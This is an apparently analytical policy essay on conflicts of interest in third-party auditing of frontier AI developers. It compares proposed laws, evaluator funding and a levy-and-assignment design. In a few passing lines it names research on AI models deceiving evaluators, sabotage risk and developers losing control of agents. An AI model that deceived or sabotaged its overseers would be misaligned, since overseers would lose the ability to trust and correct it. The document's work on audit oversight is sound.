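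Immunity lowers L, the auditor's loss from exposure in the earlier model. With L at €20 million, honesty was more profitable when the chance of exposure was above 4%. Suppose an IVO has three other clients, each worth €1.8 million in future profit. If exposure means losing its licence but paying no damages, it loses €5.4 million in profit from those clients, and the threshold rises to about 15%.

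There is a serious argument for some protection. The bill covers disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A small organisation could not pay such claims and might not find an insurer to cover them. Without protection, competent firms might refuse the work, or accept it but decline to reach conclusions on the most dangerous capabilities, as platform auditors have declined to do for duties under investigation.

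But near-total immunity goes further than this argument justifies. A cap on damages, like the one German law set for negligent financial auditors at the time of the Wirecard scandal, would expose an IVO to losses without threatening to bankrupt it. Congress could also limit the immunity to IVOs that carried out the tests in their approved plans.

The immunity covers claims for losses from a catastrophe, but its wording does not seem to cover a developer's claim that an unfairly critical report delayed a release. An IVO could therefore face more legal risk for being strict than for being lenient, as BDO may under its terms with X.

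### Changing auditors after a critical report

Neither the Illinois law nor the U.S. House of Representatives bill gives an auditor a minimum term, limits how many years it can serve, or requires a good reason to dismiss it. A developer that disliked this year's compliance audit could hire a different auditor next year, as X did. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could also replace its IVO, as long as it always retained one.

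Simultaneous reporting would make this kind of opinion shopping less useful, because the Under Secretary would already have the critical report and could order an assessment to check whether the old IVO was right. But the replaced IVO would still lose the client, and other IVOs would notice. The bill does not require a developer to tell the government why it changed IVOs, so the Under Secretary might have to infer the reason from the two reports.

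The Under Secretary could perhaps fill some of these gaps, because the bill allows any rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system. A duty to report and explain every dismissal would fit that description fairly easily. A fixed term or a ban on dismissal would restrict the developer's right to choose its auditor, so a developer might challenge it in court. Congress could avoid that dispute by writing either protection into the bill.

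### Voluntary verification in Connecticut and California

Connecticut will test a weaker form of this system that is voluntary for developers. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot that takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031. The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to check AI models for risks such as personal injury, property damage and breaches of privacy.

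Each applicant must define an acceptable level of risk, propose measurable targets, and describe how it will avoid conflicts of interest. An approved IVO must share data with the department and report to it every year. The department can suspend or remove an IVO whose checks are ineffective or misleading.

Verification gives developers limited help in court. If someone sues over an injury or property damage, the developer can offer its verification as evidence, but only if the IVO's approved work covered that type of harm. The evidence is not admissible in cases brought by the state. A developer also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make the corrections the IVO required.

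This last condition gives the IVO some power over its client. The court case could also expose a lenient IVO, since the injured person's lawyer would have good reason to question how it tested the model. But a developer that expects to fail can stay out of the pilot, and an IVO known for refusing verification may find few customers.

California's Senate Bill 813, which failed in the latest legislative session, would have offered developers a larger reward. According to AI Frontiers, it would have protected them from certain lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. This protection would have made verification more valuable to developers, giving them more reason to seek out a lenient organisation. It would also have prevented some of the lawsuits that might have revealed the leniency.

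The Connecticut pilot should produce useful evidence. According to Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, a research institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and advise whether to make it permanent. The evaluation would be more informative if the institute repeated some of the IVOs' tests, because the number of verified models alone is little evidence that the verifications were accurate. Virginia has so far only asked a state commission to study the IVO model.

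### External evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. By signing its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test those models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

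The developer finds and appoints the evaluators. It can go without them if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if it searched early enough and still found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the developer runs the search and makes the first judgement about who is qualified.

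The Code also asks developers to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. Several teams can then examine the same model, so a developer gains less from appointing one lenient evaluator. But these evaluators find problems only after people have started using the model. The Commission's power under Article 92 to appoint its own experts is therefore an important supplement to the Code.

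### The case for letting developers choose

Supporters of private verification answer the charge that developers would choose their own overseers by pointing to "regulatory markets", an idea developed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what level of safety it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a similar system and compares it to bank supervision.

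In AI Frontiers' summary of the argument, officials understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and rules fixed in advance soon fall behind the technology. Private verifiers are closer to the technology and have to compete for business, the argument goes, so they should develop better tests and update them faster. Fathom, which turned Ball's version into model legislation, also presents the system as a middle way between detailed government rules and industry self-regulation. Philanthropists fund Fathom, which accepts no donations from companies, including frontier developers.

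Letting the developer choose also has practical advantages. The developer can hire an IVO that already understands its kind of model, without waiting for an appointing body to run a tender, and it can leave an IVO that is slow, careless or too expensive. An IVO that invented a cheaper and more accurate test would win clients from its competitors, so other IVOs would have a reason to improve.

AI Frontiers accepts that verifiers need technical knowledge but objects to how these systems pay for it, and proposes that insurers hire the auditors instead. Auditors compete to provide what their customer wants, and a developer may want a quick and favourable report. Suppose one IVO offers an assessment for $5 million in eight weeks and another offers one for $3 million in three weeks. The second may have better software or may run fewer tests, and a developer racing to release its next model would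 have little reason to find out which.

American financial auditing, which Fathom cites as a model that works, relies on independent directors and a public inspector, two safeguards that lawmakers added only after Enron. The FRONTIER Act's licensing system provides some of what a public inspector does, but it has no equivalent of independent directors.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the licensing authority can tell a strict IVO from a lenient one. If it can, IVOs have to compete by doing good work more cheaply; otherwise the most lenient will tend to win. Officials who understand too little to write safety rules may also struggle to judge an IVO's methods, which is a problem for the supporters. Judging a plan is probably easier than writing one, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary consult panels of experts. Even so, someone in government would need to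 know enough to reject a bad plan that sounded convincing.

Outcomes can help officials compare IVOs when the harm is common. If users of models verified by one IVO suffered twice as many privacy breaches as users of models verified by another, Connecticut's officials could notice within a year or two. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison. Suppose a developer with a strict IVO has a 1% yearly chance of a disaster and one with a lenient IVO has a 2% chance. After five years, there is still about an 86% chance that neither has had one. In that case, the government would have learned almost nothing about which IVO was better.

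Regulatory markets are therefore better suited to frequent, measurable harms than to the catastrophic risks the FRONTIER Act covers. For catastrophic risks, the government would have to repeat tests and inspect files.

A government could also use private expertise without letting developers choose their IVOs. It could license several IVOs, let them develop competing methods and then assign one to each developer. Some IVOs would be a worse match for the models they assessed, and IVOs would have less reason to keep their prices down, but they could no longer win clients by offering easier tests.

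## How the designs would work with few AI developers and few auditors

Financial auditors have thousands of potential clients, but auditors of frontier AI developers may have fewer than ten. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act use thresholds to define which developers they cover, rather than naming them. Five companies do the vast majority of frontier AI development, according to The Next Web: Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. All five have agreed to let the US government test their models before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Meta and several Chinese companies also train advanced models, so a law with a wide reach could cover a few more developers.

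Auditors are scarce too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people, including government staff, work full time on outside safety tests of frontier AI. Among the best-known private evaluators, it estimates that METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, has 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has 15 to 20.

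Most evaluators specialise. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks, while Transluce examines models' internal workings. An audit of a whole company would also cover its security, its management and the models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole report. Large accounting firms could also work with AI evaluators.

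How many organisations can do the job depends on how thorough the audit has to be. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests a model for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Spends months gathering direct evidence and repeats some of the company's own tests | $1 million or more |
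| 3 | Monitors the whole company continuously for several years | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Looks for deliberate deception, with checks on the computing hardware | Several million dollars a year |

They call the cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered only the first level achievable straight away, and they count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at that level.

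### How evaluators are funded

Most of METR's income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a significant amount of free "tokens", the units developers use to measure and charge for the use of their models.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave the free access as an example. METR still accepted some donations from developers' employees at that time, but it has since tightened its rules.

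Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and generally asks its clients for a market fee. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses fees that depend on the result and accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a for-profit public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It has raised money from investors and is building tools to monitor AI agents. If it sells those tools to a developer it also evaluates, it will have a second source of income from that developer to protect and may be testing its own product.

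FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, charges developers market rates but limits its combined income from them to 10% of its yearly revenue, according to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*. This limit is stricter than the EU's 15% threshold for financial auditors, which applies to each client separately.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and says that some decline. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, which require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on the work and make the contract terms confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. The approval requirement still gives OpenAI a kind of control that a company normally lacks over its financial auditor.

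An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on a developer. Suppose a non-profit has a cash budget of $10 million and uses $1 million of free tokens from one company. Its accounts would show no income from that company, even though the company supplied about 9% of its resources. Losing access is the larger danger, because an evaluator can't test unreleased models without it. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may put implicit pressure on evaluators to avoid findings that could lose them future access. A legal right of access would therefore protect METR's independence more than a new source of fees would.

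### Shares, jobs and secrecy

Many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they might audit, often because they used to work there. Excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no direct stake in the company they audit, and that other team members disclose any stake they have. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell at short notice. Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any conflict with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she also signed an agreement not to disparage it, though she believes a strict reading is unlikely to be enforceable. An audit law should cancel such agreements where they would restrict an auditor's report.

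An individual auditor may care more about a future job at a developer than about the audit firm's profit. If a developer would pay an evaluator $300,000 a year more than the audit firm does, the evaluator would earn an extra $900,000 over three years there. That is about as much as a critical report cost the whole firm in the earlier example. Changing who pays the firm would not affect this incentive. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, they would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor.

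Secrecy makes these conflicts hard to see. Inside METR, only the researchers involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use a codename for it, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). This reduces leaks, which is one reason a developer might trust METR with a model. But outsiders can't check an auditor for conflicts if they don't know who its clients are. A regulator could keep a confidential register of clients, shareholdings and job offers, and publish the parts that would not reveal an unreleased model.

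### Short tests and frequent releases

Before one of OpenAI's releases, the longest that any outside tester had continuous access was between two and three weeks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Because developers also change their models after release, Brundage and colleagues recommend automatic monitoring of fast changes, a new review after each major release or incident, and a deeper review of the company's management once or twice a year.

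Apollo Research goes further and calls for "embedded" evaluators, who would work alongside a developer's employees and have the same access. It argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development.

Both proposals favour a long relationship between auditor and developer. An auditor that already knows a developer's systems can start testing a new model at once and compare it with the last one. But the more closely auditors work with the developer's staff, the greater the familiarity threat, particularly if they hope to work for the developer later.

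### Rules for evaluators and an overseer

The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations including METR and Transluce founded in December 2025, recommends a baseline standard called AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 rules out payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, what access they had and any limits on publication. Readers can use these disclosures to judge how much weight to give a report, but disclosure doesn't make the evaluator less dependent on the client.

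Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should avoid material dependence on any one client and keep auditing separate from consulting. They also want standard contracts that make it harder for companies to shop for favourable auditors. At the third level of assurance, someone other than the audited company must pay. They consider the evidence too limited to recommend a specific alternative, but they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. They wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

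They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. It would inspect audits, withdraw auditors' credentials, and write standards for the government to approve. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it recruit. To reduce the risk of capture, it would have several sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and audit industries. Several governments could share the power to appoint and remove the board.

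Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could win this work, so they have an interest in a large private audit market. But several of their proposals would also restrict those organisations.

### Six developers and three auditors

Suppose a law covers six developers, each paying $2 million for a yearly audit, and only three organisations can do the work. If the three auditors share the work equally, each has two clients and gets half of its audit income from each one.

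An auditor could not meet a 15% limit from these fees alone, because it would need at least seven clients and there are only six developers. Even if it audited all six for equal fees, it would get 16.7% of its income from each.

The auditor could instead raise money from donors, governments or companies that aren't frontier developers. For a $2 million client to provide no more than 15% of its income, the auditor needs a total income of at least $13.3 million. Its two audits bring in $4 million, so it would need another $9.3 million from these other sources. Under FAR.AI's stricter rule, the same two audits would require a total income of $40 million. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* shows that an evaluator can raise large sums, but few others are likely to do so.

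A large accounting firm would easily meet the limit on the share of income from one client, but its AI audit team could still depend on two clients, as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit than 10% or 15%. If there were three auditors and they had no other income, the limit would have to be 50%, which would restrict very little.

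An auditor that depends on two clients would also lose more from a dismissal than the earlier model implies. That model counts only the lost profit, because an auditor with many clients can move its staff to other work, but an auditor with two may have no other work for them. If it kept its specialists for a year while looking for new work, it would lose most of the $2 million fee, rather than a profit of perhaps $400,000.

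### What rotation, assignment and a pooled fund would change

Under a rotation rule, the same three auditors would exchange clients. When one auditor reached its time limit with a developer, the other two would already be busy, so one of them would have to give up a client to take on that developer. Each auditor would still have two clients. A new auditor might find its predecessor's mistakes, but both would have a reason to be tactful, because the predecessor could soon be reviewing the new auditor's work.

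If one of the other two auditors had sold the developer monitoring tools, only one candidate for successor would remain.

Assignment would stop a developer from punishing its auditor by dismissing it. But a developer would know that one of only three organisations would audit it, and could court all of them in advance with free access, research partnerships and job offers. The appointing body would also find it hard to discipline a careless auditor, because expelling one of the three would leave the other two with 50% more work each.

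A pooled fund would prevent a developer from bargaining over the audit budget. But if developers still chose their auditors, an auditor that lost one of its two clients would lose half its payments from the fund, just as it would lose half its fees if developers paid it directly.

 Rotation, assignment and a pooled fund would all leave experts' shareholdings, their job prospects and their need for access as they were.

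### A combined design

A law could combine a levy, assignment and repeated tests under one independent overseer, similar to the one Brundage and colleagues propose.

1. **Levy.** Each year the overseer estimates the cost of all audits and divides it among the developers in proportion to the computing power they use for AI development, with a minimum payment. A developer that makes a loss still pays.
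2. **Panel.** The overseer admits lead auditors and specialists. They disclose clients, shares, free access and recent employers, and a lead auditor may not sell other services to any developer the law covers.
3. **Assignment.** The overseer draws lots among the qualified auditors without a conflict. The auditor serves one five-year term with that developer, and only the overseer can remove it. The terms end in different years, so that no more than two developers change auditor at once.
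4. **Access and reporting.** The developer must provide the models, documents and computing power that the auditor needs. Drafts and final reports go to the overseer and the developer at the same time. The developer can correct errors in writing and ask to remove secrets from the public version, but the overseer decides.
5. **Repeated tests.** The overseer's staff repeat a random sample of tests on stored versions of the models, and choose the sample after the auditor has filed its results.

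The earlier formula gives roughly the share of tests the overseer has to repeat. Suppose an assigned auditor can save $0.3 million by skipping work, a repeated test reveals the fault half the time, and an auditor that is caught loses its place on the panel for three years, forgoing $4.8 million in profit. The overseer then has to repeat more than 12.5% of the tests. Repeating one in six would leave some margin.

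### An illustrative budget

The budget below assumes a yearly audit at roughly the second level of assurance and four major releases per developer each year. The price ranges for audits and reviews follow the estimates by Brundage and colleagues, and the other amounts are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full audits | 6 at $2 million | $12 million |
| Reviews of new models | 24 at $0.5 million | $12 million |
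| Repeated tests | One-sixth of the work above | $4 million |
| Overseer's other staff | 40 people at $250,000 | $10 million |
| Training and practice audits for new auditors | Fixed sum | $3 million |
| Reserve for urgent investigations | Fixed sum | $4 million |
| Total | | $45 million |

The total averages $7.5 million per developer. A levy of 0.05% on the $740 billion of capital spending in the earlier example would raise about eight times that total. If lawmakers wanted continuous audits at $5 million each, the total would rise to $66 million, including $7 million for repeated tests. The largest developers could still easily afford their share.

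### Where the design could fail

The design is more likely to run short of people than of money. At $250,000 per person, the audits and reviews would employ 96 people, and the overseer would need about 56 more for its own work and the repeated tests. Together they would be a large share of the few hundred people now in the field, some of whom work for governments. Barnes has written that METR's fundraising limits its recruitment, especially given what AI companies now pay. If competition doubled the cost per person, the same budget would pay for half as many people.

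Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills auditors need. This would help, but not in the first year. A law could begin with the developers whose models pose the greatest risks and add the others as the panel grew.

Reviews could also fall behind releases. Each auditor would review eight new models a year, which would take 24 weeks at three weeks each. That is manageable if the releases are spread out. If both of an auditor's clients released a model in the same week, the auditor would need two full teams, or one developer would have to wait. Developers would then press for fixed deadlines, which may have made some FDA drug reviews less careful.

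The threat of expulsion may not be credible with only three auditors. If auditors expected the overseer to expel a firm in only half the cases it caught, the expected penalty would halve and the overseer would have to repeat more than 25% of the tests. Smaller penalties, such as fines or the loss of one client, would be easier to use. The overseer could also keep a small audit team of its own to take over temporarily.

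A single body would assign auditors, set their budgets and judge their work. A government that wanted to protect its leading developers, or punish one of them, would need to capture only that body. Assigning auditors by lot and publishing reports would make interference easier to notice. Sharing appointments to the body's board among several governments would make interference harder, but could also make it harder to reach agreement.

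### The case for firm-pays audits with strict licensing

A licensing system could start sooner, because it needs no levy or appointing body and developers already work with several evaluators. Developers that wanted more audits could pay for them without waiting for a public budget. Brundage and colleagues add that relying mainly on private auditors limits how much power over AI oversight any one institution holds.

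The small market strengthens this case in some ways. A licensing authority overseeing six developers could read every report and ask about every change of auditor, which the PCAOB can't do for thousands of companies. The shortage of auditors also gives them some bargaining power. If all three were fully booked, a developer that dismissed one could hire another only by displacing a competitor, and the dismissed auditor could then take on that competitor as a client.

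Strict licensing could remove much of the remaining pressure. The licence could require a five-year contract that the developer can't end without permission, a standard fee, simultaneous reporting, repeated tests and a ban on other services. The developer would still pay, but it could not use the payment to threaten the auditor. There is no direct evidence that fees have made AI evaluators lenient, and the Gujarat experiment can't show how much assigning auditors would add to these licence terms.

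The developer would still make the first choice, and with three candidates it would soon learn which was the most lenient. The authority could withdraw that auditor's licence, but would hesitate with only two others left. It would have the same difficulty expelling an auditor under the combined design. But leniency would win an auditor more clients only under licensing, where developers choose, so a weak overseer would do more damage there than under assignment.

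That advantage has to justify the cost and delay of creating an appointing body. The advantage is largest for judgements that are hard to check by repeating tests, such as whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a dangerous model. For routine tests that another team can repeat cheaply, strict licensing might work nearly as well.
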